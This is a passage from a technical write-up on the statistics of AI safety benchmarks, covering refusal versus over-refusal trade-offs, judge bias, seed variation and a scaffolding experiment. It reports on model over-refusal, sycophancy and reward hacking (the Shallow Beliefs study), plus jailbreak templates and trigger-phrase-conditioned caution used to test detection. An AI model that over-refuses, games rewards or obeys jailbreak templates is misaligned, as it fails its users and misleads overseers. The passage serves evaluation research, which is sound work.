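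Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that more refusals of harmless requests count as a higher score, makes all three benchmarks measure strictness in the same direction and raises their average correlation from −0.18 to 0.78. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked how well 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the full ranking of models by their average score on the three benchmarks. The correlation between the 25-item ranking and the full ranking was 0.79 before the reversal and 0.96 after it.

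The reversed average measures strictness precisely, but a higher score is no longer always better. A developer can use it to describe what an intervention did, but still needs the original scoring direction to judge whether users benefit. A pooled test of benefit has to keep that original direction for harmless requests, even though this makes the average harder to interpret.

The negative correlations would also make these three benchmarks violate Frick's condition in a trial that treats some AI models and not others, because the OR-Bench-Hard row of the correlation matrix sums to 1 − 0.67 − 0.77 = −0.44.

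### Safety scores and general capability

Some safety metrics may instead share an outcome that has little to do with safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether more capable models score higher on safety benchmarks. They standardised scores from 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum that varies most between models. It accounted for 71% of the variance among 26 chat models, and they used it as a capability score. They then oriented every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and measured each one's rank correlation with the capability score.

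| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear contexts | Answering correctly when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous contexts | Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 |
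| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark did. A developer could improve both scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice that Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The larger model would probably also have been more sycophantic, at least in that generation of models, so greater capability can improve some safety metrics while worsening others.

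Later studies found less uniform results. Desai and colleagues confirmed that scores on benchmarks labelled as ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability than with one another. The correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning scores than with other bias scores. Their main findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

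*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents make dangerous choices, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a capability rating based on users' votes.

The choice of models can also change the answer. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured capability with two knowledge tests and compared it with two kinds of safety: avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreaks.

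| Safety measure | Original set of models | Expanded set of models |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

The confidence intervals for both changes include zero, so the expansion does not establish that the relationships differ between the two sets, but it does make any single correlation a poor basis for predicting an intervention's effect. Wang and colleagues found an even larger shift between two agent benchmarks, one testing whether models recognise harmless records of agent behaviour and the other testing whether they avoid harmful tasks. The correlation across seven models was −0.64, which suggested a strong trade-off, but across 18 models it was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive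 or negative.

### From differences between models to changes within one

These correlations are all calculated across different models, while a safety intervention changes one model. Psychologists face the same problem when they use differences between people to predict changes within a person. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes research by Fisher and colleagues on fear and avoidance. The two were only positively correlated across people, but the correlations within individuals varied widely, and a few people became more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid.

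*Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* explains that group results apply to individuals only under ergodicity. Roughly, this means that every individual follows the same process as the group, and that the process does not change over time. Language models are unlikely to meet this condition, because they differ in size, training data and developer, and an intervention changes the process that produced the model.

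The two kinds of comparison can give different results for the link between refusal and over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. With 21 models, an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.46 to 0.41, which excludes a relationship as strong as the one between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard. However, the measures differ, because Al Hasan and Biswas count a harmless response to a harmful prompt as safe even if the model did not refuse.

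Differences in quality between models could also hide a trade-off. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata-7B did worse on both, at 40.7% and 11.7%. Such differences raise the correlation between the two rates, which can cancel out the downward effect of differences in strictness. Making either model stricter might still reduce its unsafe answers but increase its refusals of harmless prompts.

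Training experiments provide more direct evidence, and some show the expected trade-off. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that safety training brought the rate of successful defence against harmful prompts above 90% on two models and 75% on a third. The refusal rate for harmless prompts that looked toxic also rose, to above 20%.

The choice of harmless training examples can reduce the trade-off. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* changed these examples to more closely resemble what triggers refusals. Attacks on one benchmark then succeeded 9.7% of the time, down from 84.55%, with much less over-refusal than under standard safety training. Less closely matched examples led to fewer successful attacks but more refusals. In the notation above, well-chosen examples can add a positive direct effect on harmless requests that offsets part of the loss from greater strictness.

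A weak correlation between two metrics across models also doesn't reliably show how an intervention will affect them. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that making Llama-3-8B more truthful also weakened its refusal of harmful requests, although truthfulness and strictness are almost unrelated across models.

An intervention's effect on a related behaviour can also depend on how the benchmark tests that behaviour. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) trained models to be less sycophantic and compared them with versions that had ordinary fine-tuning. In the larger model, sycophancy fell by 62.0% in relative terms, but refusal of harmful requests rose by only 2.1%. When the same requests ended with a sentence urging the model to comply, refusal rose by 41.1%. Two refusal benchmarks could therefore show very different effects for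 this intervention, depending on whether their prompts include pressure from the user.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares training a model to refuse with training it to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. It uses two pairs of models. The first pair differed only in the type of safety training, while the second, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in data, architecture and capability. The two comparisons generally showed similar patterns, but only in the first can we attribute them to the safety training.

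Loadings estimated across models are therefore best used to predict the signs of an intervention's effects before testing it. Both kinds of evidence support the prediction that refusal and over-refusal will rise together, but a developer still has to measure each effect on the model in question.

### Short adaptive tests

Item response models also make testing cheaper, which matters if developers want to check every version of a model. An adaptive test chooses each item according to the answers so far. It picks the item with the most information at the current estimate of ability, where

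information = aⱼ²P(1 − P)

An item provides the most information about a model when it discriminates sharply and the model has an even chance of passing it. An item the model almost always passes adds little information.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 items were enough to rank models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark (correlation 0.91). The method cut costs by at least 80% on every benchmark where it reached a correlation of 0.9, but did not reach that level on SafetyBench. On HarmBench, random items worked as well as adaptively chosen ones.

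They fitted one trait to each benchmark but acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to hidden instructions. They also warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the models tested. A new intervention may not affect an item that separates existing models well. If training teaches a model to refuse only certain kinds of request, a test of six or ten items could easily miss the change or exaggerate it.

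Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a way to detect such selective changes. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible on every HarmBench item, only on items in the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They then measured how improbable each pattern of passes and failures was given the model's overall ability. An improbable pattern would be failing easy items and passing hard ones. They set the threshold to flag 10% of models without the instruction.

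The check flagged 90% of the runs in which the instruction covered one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those in which the instruction covered every item. General caution mostly looked like higher ability, raising the ability estimate by a median of 1.69 units, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the selective versions. A developer could run the same check after safety training. An improbable pattern would suggest that the training had changed how the model responds to particular kinds of request, and that the gain might not carry over to other refusal benchmarks.

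## What counts as an independent measurement

The pooled tests of the invented suite assumed that the errors in its four results are independent. In a trial, analysts can estimate the covariance between outcomes instead, because the same patients provide them all. For outcomes A and B in one treatment group, Lachin uses the patients who have both measurements:

covariance of the two averages = σ_AB × n_AB / (n_A × n_B)

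Here σ_AB is the covariance of the outcomes across patients, n_A and n_B are the numbers of patients with a value for outcome A and for outcome B, and n_AB is the number with both. If every patient has both values, the two averages are as strongly correlated as the outcomes.

In a benchmark suite, n_AB is zero because a jailbreak prompt has no truthfulness score. The formula therefore gives a covariance of zero, as the pooled tests assumed. But it covers only errors from the choice of items. All four metrics also compare the same two models, often with the same judge, so they can share errors that affect every item and can't be detected from the item scores.

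### Answers, items, runs and model families

The unit of analysis is what the analyst counts as one independent observation. In most clinical trials it is the patient. A benchmark study has several possible units, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Unit | What stays fixed | What a significant result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answer | The items and both models | The two models behave differently on these exact items |
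| Item | Both models | The two models behave differently on items of this kind |
| Training run | The base model and the training method | The method tends to change this base model in this way |
| Model family | The training method | The method tends to work on models like those tested |

The item is the right unit for a developer deciding whether to release a trained model, because users will get that particular model. The item is also the right unit when the intervention only adds an instruction to the prompt, since this involves no training. A researcher who recommends a training method is making a broader claim about what will happen when other people use it, so each trained model counts as one observation, however many questions it answers.

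A drug trial would have the same problem if the drug's strength varied from batch to batch and every patient received the same batch. With more patients, the trial would measure that batch's effect more precisely, but it wouldn't show how the next batch would perform. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, therefore treats training seeds as its units and notes that 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent seeds. Even eight runs can leave a lot of uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the true success rate reaches 37% if none of them succeeds.

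### Noise from answers and from items

Language models can answer the same question differently each time. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang calls the resulting variation prediction noise, and calls the variation from the choice of questions data noise. The two add up:

total variance = variance of the items' expected scores + average variance of repeated answers to one item

Data noise is the familiar sampling error from the choice of items, and it remains even if a model always gives the same answer.

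Wang measured both kinds of noise on more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. If data noise contributed 1 point and prediction noise 2 points, the total standard error would be √5, or 2.2 points. Averaging ten answers to each question would reduce the total to √1.4, or 1.2 points, without adding questions. The relative size of the two depends on temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

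When each model answers each item once, Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of a paired difference is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is a model's score and n is the number of items. With the invented suite's starting scores, this gives 2.3, 2.9, 1.7 and 1.3 points, compared with actual values of 2.0, 2.9, 1.2 and 1.3.

All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the balance could differ on safety benchmarks. Answers to safety prompts do vary between runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran the refusal benchmark SORRY-Bench five times on the same models at a temperature of 0.7. The results generally varied more for models fine-tuned on a small dataset than for the original ones.

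### Templates and duplicates

Items are not independent if they are variations on one another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,212 jailbreak prompts from HarmBench. Each prompt puts one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 templates, which are reusable texts meant to get past a model's safeguards. The average template appears in 13 prompts. If safety training teaches a model to recognise a template, the results on all of that template's prompts can change together.

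A clustered standard error allows for this by treating each family of related items as a unit. With dᵢ as the change on item i and d̄ as the average change, the analyst adds up dᵢ − d̄ within each family, squares each family's total, and sums the squares:

clustered standard error = √[Σ over families (Σ within family (dᵢ − d̄))²] / n

If families have m items each and changes within a family have a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r. If the 300 jailbreak items in the invented suite came from 30 templates with ten items each, and r were 0.2, the factor would be 2.8. The z-value for jailbreak resistance would then fall from 3.46 to 2.07. The HarmBench case is more complicated because its prompts share requests as well as templates. An analyst can add the variance clustered by template to the variance clustered by request, then subtract the ordinary variance,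 which would otherwise be counted twice.

Benchmarks that overlap also have correlated results. According to Fraser and colleagues, SORRY-Bench combines and extends ten earlier safety benchmarks, so a suite that includes it alongside one of those ten may test some requests twice. If two benchmarks of equal size share half their items, their estimated effects have a correlation of about 0.5.

When every pair of z-values has the same correlation r, the pooled statistic is

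Z = Σzₖ / √(K + K(K − 1)r)

For the invented suite, a correlation of 0.5 between metrics reduces Z from 3.61 to 2.28, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 1.96. Four metrics carry as much information as 1.6 independent ones at a correlation of 0.5, and as much as 1.2 at 0.8. Correlations this high would require a lot of overlap, which is unlikely between a jailbreak benchmark and a truthfulness benchmark but plausible between two jailbreak benchmarks.

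Positive correlation between metrics makes their average effect less precise but makes the difference between their effects more precise, because subtracting one effect from another cancels the noise they share. Ignoring the correlation therefore overstates the evidence for an overall benefit and understates the evidence that the effects differ.

An analyst can estimate this kind of covariance from a single pair of models by using the bootstrap. The analyst groups related prompts into families, both within and across benchmarks, then draws families at random with replacement, recalculates all K effects, and repeats this thousands of times. The recalculated effects show how the sampling errors vary together, which correlations across different models cannot show.

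### A shared judge

A judge that misreads answers at random adds noise and usually shrinks the measured effect. The item scores already reflect this noise, so the usual standard errors include it. The danger is a judge that treats the two versions of the model differently. We can write the estimated effect as

δ̂ₖ = δₖ + Bₖ + random error

where Bₖ is bias, the part of the measured change that comes from the judge. A covariance matrix describes only the random error.

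Suppose the training has no effect on the invented model's behaviour but gives its answers a tone that raises the judge's scores by 3 points on every metric. The expected total is 12 points, with a standard error of 3.96, so the raw-scale pooled test would give a Z of about 3.0. Four times as many items would raise Z to about 6.1. An equality test in percentage points would not detect the bias either, because it is the same on every metric.

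Safety training often changes a model's tone, since many refusals begin with an apology. Superficial features such as apologetic language can change judges' safety preferences by up to 98%, according to *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), as described in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

The judge's prompt also affects the scores. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge model with 12 versions of its prompt, and the measured rate of harmful responses differed by up to 24.2 points between prompts. Using the same prompt before and after an intervention would cancel some of this effect, but only if the prompt affects both sets of scores equally.

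Chang and colleagues show how large a judge's bias can be. Their main judge, the classifier WildGuard, put the average rate of non-refusal on jailbreak prompts at 52.8%. After they audited its labels, their estimate fell to 27.8%, because WildGuard had missed many refusals. If it never labelled a non-refusal as a refusal, it detected about 65% of refusals. Missing a constant share of refusals only shrinks a true gain, but a change in refusal style could create a false gain. Suppose a model refused 60% of requests before and after training, but its refusals became clearer, so the judge detected 75% of them instead of 65%. The measured refusal rate would rise from 39% to 45%.

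Asking the same judge repeatedly does not solve this. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) judged each response three times, using one judge model with differently worded prompts, and acknowledges that the three judgments may share systematic errors.

Different judges help less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the same formula as for correlated metrics, nine judges were worth

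9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6 independent votes. On 51 questions, all nine judges were wrong, and the panel was only 0.2 points more accurate than its best member. This panel did not judge safety, but safety judges could well share errors too, for example if they all mistake an apology for a refusal.

Human labels provide a better check if the annotators do not know which version of the model wrote each answer. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a check for three training methods on 200 harmless prompts. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the refusal rate was 19.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 9.0% for the proposed method. With human annotators, the rates were 21.5% and 10.0%. The judge slightly underestimated both rates, but it measured a similar improvement,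 10.5 points compared with the annotators' 11.5.

### Shared settings and scoring code

Software that every benchmark uses can bias several metrics at once. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to train models to refuse selected kinds of request, the evaluation code searches the judge's output for a set phrase. If the phrase is missing, the code records that the model did not refuse, even if the output was malformed. This error lowers scores for refusing harmful requests and raises scores for answering harmless ones. The code did not log malformed outputs, so nobody can count them now.

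Settings such as temperature can have a similar effect. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness of their fine-tuned Llama models but had no clear effect on their Mistral models. A developer who runs every benchmark at one temperature would need to rerun part of the suite at other settings to see how much the results depend on it. Counting malformed outputs separately before and after training would reveal some scoring errors.

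### One training run behind every metric

The z-values of the invented suite also leave out the variation between training runs. The random seed usually determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters, so two runs of the same procedure with different seeds produce different models.

Wang explains why more items do not remove this variation. The random errors in separate answers are independent, so they average out. A training seed can affect many items in the same direction. If v is the variance of the score on a typical item, and r is the average correlation between items across runs, then

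variance of the benchmark score = (v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With 500 items and a variance v of 0.25 per item, a correlation r of only 0.01 between items raises the standard deviation of the mean score from 2.2 points to 5.5, and adding more items cannot bring it below 5.

Suppose each effect in the invented suite varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, independently across metrics. The variance of each estimate then grows by 4², or 16. Training five models instead of one and averaging their results would reduce this extra variance to 3.2. The table assumes that the average effects stay the same.

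| Metric | z, items only | z, one run | z, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-request refusal | 5.90 | 2.67 | 4.43 |
| Jailbreak resistance | 3.46 | 2.03 | 2.94 |
| Truthfulness | 1.64 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Answering harmless requests | −3.78 | −1.19 | −2.25 |
| All four pooled | 3.61 | 2.00 | 3.02 |

Run variation weakens the evidence of harm as well as the evidence of benefit. With one run, the developer could no longer say that the training method tends to make models worse at answering harmless requests. The Gail-Simon statistic, which tests for effects with opposite signs, would fall from 14.3 to 1.4, well below its threshold. Cochran's Q in percentage points would fall from 59.6 to about 9.5 (p = 0.02), so the test would still reject equal effects. The original z-value of −3.78 is still the right one for deciding whether to release this particular trained model.

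The assumption that runs vary independently across metrics is doubtful. If a run happens to produce a stricter model, that model will probably refuse more harmful requests and answer fewer harmless ones. In the extreme case, strictness would raise harmful-request refusal and jailbreak resistance each by as much as it lowered the rate of answering harmless requests, and truthfulness would vary separately. Some of the variation would then cancel in the total, and the raw-scale Z would be about 2.75 instead of 2.13. But the 17-point difference between the effects on harmful-request refusal and harmless requests would become less certain, and its z-value would fall from 2.8 to 2.0.

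### How much do training runs differ?

Chang and colleagues provide the most thorough recent evidence on safety. They pretrained three separate one-billion-parameter models on each of 25 data mixtures, then gave every model the same safety training with two different seeds, which produced 150 models. The data mixture explained 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts, the pretraining run explained 32%, and the safety training seed explained 19%.

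Estimating a data mixture's average from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between mixtures. When Chang and colleagues compared two mixtures using one model from each, the result contradicted the ranking from all the models 23.4% of the time. Using three pretrained models reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

A developer who starts from a fixed base model faces only the variation from safety training. If the same percentages apply to the 3.44-point error, that variation has a standard deviation of about 2 points. A developer who claims that a method works on other base models must also allow for variation between pretraining runs. The jailbreak template that worked best against one model was also the best against a second model 67% of the time if only the safety-training seed differed, but 27% of the time if the pretraining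 run differed. A jailbreak benchmark with few templates could therefore give quite different results on two base models built from the same data.

Larger differences can appear in ordinary fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models on two harmless datasets, using five seeds for each combination. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a 9-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. So 4 points is a pessimistic but plausible choice for the invented suite.

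*Safety for Whom?* compared two seeds on five metrics, across three training recipes and up to 12 passes through the data. Each metric's largest difference between seeds ranged from 2.3 points for unsafe responses to 8.0 points for over-refusal on XSTest. The two over-refusal measures were the least stable.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* found much less variation. It trained three models with three methods and five seeds each, and the standard deviations on seven safety and over-refusal metrics were all below 1 point. But the data order was the same in every run, which removes one source of randomness. The training sets had only 500 examples, and the models generated their answers without random sampling.

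Results outside safety are just as mixed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. One bad run can damage several metrics at once: in the worst run, the logic score fell by about 20 points, and the model ignored the requested answer format on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. By contrast, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found that three nearly identical runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, differed by about 2 points on average. It attributes most of the variation on individual benchmarks to sampling noise.

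Many safety studies train each model once, mainly because of the cost. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) uses a single model for most of its results because evaluating a model many times is cheap compared with retraining it. *SHARD* (2026) sampled new answers from one trained model five times and notes that this does not replace repeated training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, says that its uncertainty estimates do not capture the full variation between runs.

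### Estimating covariance from a few runs

Repeated runs could in principle take the place of patients, since each run has a score on every metric. But trials have hundreds of patients, and few developers can afford more than about five runs. That is a small number for estimating a covariance matrix, which has ten distinct entries for four metrics and 55 for ten.

With five runs, the estimate of even one metric's standard deviation is very uncertain. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Correlations are even more uncertain, because two metrics that are unrelated across runs can easily have a correlation anywhere between −0.88 and 0.88 in a sample of five.

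Tests that need the inverse of the covariance matrix can't be computed when there are no more runs than metrics. For example, three runs of a four-metric suite vary in at most two independent directions, so some weighted sums of the metrics show no variation across those runs. Hotelling's T-squared would have to divide by that zero variance.

An analyst can avoid estimating the whole matrix by choosing the weights in advance and reducing each run to one pooled score. The variance of that score already includes the effect of any correlation between metrics, so it is the only variance the analyst has to estimate. With five before-and-after differences, a t-test has four degrees of freedom, and the one-sided 5% threshold rises from 1.645 to 2.13. A single planned comparison between metrics, such as the gain in refusal minus the change on harmless requests, works the same way. Testing whether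 all K effects are equal still requires K − 1 comparisons and their covariances.

Small differences need many more runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting a difference Δ between two training methods, with 90% power, takes about

2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]² runs of each method

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With their estimate of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs of each method, and a difference of 3.2 points takes 40. They could not afford either number.

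### Permuting whole runs

A permutation test does not assume a normal distribution or require an estimate of the covariance matrix. If an intervention made no difference, the labels "treated" and "untreated" would be arbitrary. The analyst reassigns the labels in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Each run keeps all its metrics when its label changes, which preserves the correlation between them.

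*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used this test in a study of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score without solving it. Models that learn to do this in training can start to misbehave more widely. To try to prevent this wider misbehaviour, Jose and Stastny first trained a model on documents that describe reward hacking as acceptable. They then compared four reinforcement learning runs on that model with five on the original, averaging ten measures of misbehaviour into one score per run.

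The documents seemed to make the problem worse. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them, so the two groups did not overlap. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, which gives p = 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest value possible with so few runs. Jose and Stastny also show error bars based on all the evaluation samples pooled, and warn that these can understate the variation between runs. If all four runs with the documents started from one document-trained model, as the description suggests, the test on runs captures only the variation from reinforcement learning. Repeating the document training could give different results.

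If the runs come in pairs with matching seeds, the analyst can instead reverse the sign of each pair's difference. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that this requires the two runs in each pair to be interchangeable when there is no effect, or the differences to be independent and symmetric around zero. Five pairs allow only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.06, compared with 0.03 for six pairs.

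Both tests hold the items fixed, so a significant result may not carry over to new items. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* addresses this with a two-stage bootstrap, which draws seeds and then draws prompts within each selected seed. This is better than resampling the prompts alone, but it can still understate the uncertainty. Every run answered the same prompts, so a prompt set that happens to favour one method favours it in all five runs. Drawing prompts separately for each run averages out part of that error. Drawing one set of prompts and using it for every selected run is safer.

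The study analyses its three base models separately. Its proposed method significantly outperformed the strongest competing method on four of the five over-refusal benchmarks for two models and on all five for the third. A claim about base models in general would rest on a sample of three, so a one-sided sign-flip test across models could not give a p-value below 0.125, even if every model improved.

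## What published experiments show when each metric is examined

An equality test needs an effect and a standard error for every metric, and Gringras's scaffolding experiment provides both. It also includes a pooled analysis and an equality test, which Gringras publicly registered before collecting the data.

### Three scaffolds on four benchmarks

Six models from six companies answered 2,617 items, once directly and once through each of three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model works in steps and can use a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the prompt. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits each question into parts, answers them in separate calls, and combines the results. The multi-agent scaffold adds a critic, which is the same model told to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false statements. The model can then revise its answer once. Of all these additions,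 only the critic is meant to make answers safer.

The suite had 800 items from BBQ, 817 from TruthfulQA, 500 on sycophancy and 500 from the mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench. The analysis covers 60,112 answers. Gringras excluded another 2,696, mostly sycophancy answers from the wrong version of Gemini, so the sycophancy results cover five models.

The table shows each scaffold's effect in percentage points, compared with direct answers. The standard errors in brackets are the widths of the published 90% intervals divided by 3.29.

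| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 (0.31) | −7.55 (0.64) | −8.31 (0.50) |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 (0.41) | +4.13 (0.58) | −19.35 (0.73) |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 (0.86) | +2.06 (0.75) | +0.24 (1.10) |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.24 (0.69) | −0.48 (0.46) | +6.68 (1.01) |
| All answers pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |
| Cochran's Q | 57 | 197 | 512 |

In the pooled analysis, models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time without a scaffold. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 points. Both losses are statistically significant but also pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. Only four of the 12 separate effects pass the same test: the critic's effect on XSTest/OR-Bench and three of ReAct's. Someone who saw only the pooled results could therefore miss this variation and conclude that neither ReAct nor the multi-agent scaffold matters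 much.

Gringras's equality test covers all three scaffolds at once, with three degrees of freedom per scaffold, or nine in total. The test statistic was 938.0, far above the 5% threshold of 16.9.

A joint test can reject because of one scaffold alone, so Cochran's Q for each scaffold adds information. The benchmarks have separate items, and the published intervals keep all the models' answers to an item together, so the four estimates can be treated as independent. For the multi-agent scaffold, the weights 1/s² are 2.45 for BBQ, 2.94 for TruthfulQA, 1.79 for sycophancy and 4.68 for XSTest/OR-Bench. The weighted average effect is −0.42 points, and

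Q = 2.45 × (−7.13)² + 2.94 × 4.55² + 1.79 × 2.48² + 4.68 × (−0.06)² ≈ 125 + 61 + 11 + 0 = 197

The threshold for three degrees of freedom is 7.81, so the test rejects equality for every scaffold. For ReAct, the rejection depends on one benchmark, XSTest/OR-Bench. Without it, Q drops to 2.7 on two degrees of freedom, which is compatible with the same small effect on the other three benchmarks.

Gringras therefore answered three of the four questions. The scaffolds have effects, none improves safety overall on this mix of benchmarks, and their effects are unequal. Gringras did not formally test whether any scaffold improves every metric, but each clearly lowered at least one.

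### A critic that helps on two benchmarks and hurts on a third

The critic's effects differ in sign as well as size. The squared z-values add up to 57.7 for the two benchmarks that rose and 141.0 for the two that fell. The Gail-Simon statistic is the smaller of these sums, and it exceeds the threshold of 5.43.

The pooled loss of 0.8 points mostly reflects BBQ and TruthfulQA, because together they supply almost two thirds of the answers. When the benchmarks are weighted equally, the loss is 0.46 points (95% interval −1.06 to 0.14) and is no longer significant. Without BBQ, the same calculation gives an average gain of 1.9 points (z = 5.4), so a developer who had not run a bias benchmark would have had strong evidence that the critic makes models safer.

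The BBQ score combines two opposite effects. In half of the questions, the text gives no answer and "unknown" is correct. With the critic, accuracy on these rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. On the other half, where the text gives the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. These changes average to the 7.55-point loss in the table. A plausible explanation is that a critic checking for bias makes models less likely to give any answer about a person, even when the text supports it.

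A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Gringras had the models review their answers to 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA items, varying the strength of the instructions but keeping the number of calls the same. The strongest instructions to check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. On questions whose text gave the answer, "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% without a review to 31.6%. The strongest instructions to check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six models, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. The mildest instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, so the extra calls alone do not explain the large losses.

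The gain of 6.68 points on XSTest/OR-Bench under map-reduce also needs careful interpretation, because three quarters of the prompts are harmless and a model can raise its score by refusing less. GPT-5.2 improved on harmless prompts, refusing 37.1% of them instead of 57.1%. But Llama 4's refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

Gringras had predicted some of these results in the registration. The critic reduced sycophancy, as expected. The expected rise in over-refusal was small and could be due to chance (30.9% to 32.0%, p = 0.10). Gringras also expected TruthfulQA scores to stay the same under every scaffold, but they rose with the critic and fell sharply under map-reduce.

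### Opposite effects on different models

Averages over models can hide as much as averages over benchmarks. Map-reduce seemed to leave sycophancy unchanged, but the five models responded very differently.

| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
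| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Even an analysis that ignores the pairing of items gives z-values of −5.5 for Opus and +7.6 for Llama. Gringras's test also clearly rejects equal scaffold effects across models on this benchmark (Wald statistic 183.9 on 12 degrees of freedom).

The published counts show how much movement the average hides. Of 2,473 pairs of answers, 336 went from sycophantic to non-sycophantic and 330 went the other way. The paired formulas give

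effect = (336 − 330)/2,473 = 0.24 points

standard error = √(666 − 6²/2,473)/2,473 = 1.04 points

So 27% of the answers changed category, and the changes almost exactly cancelled out.

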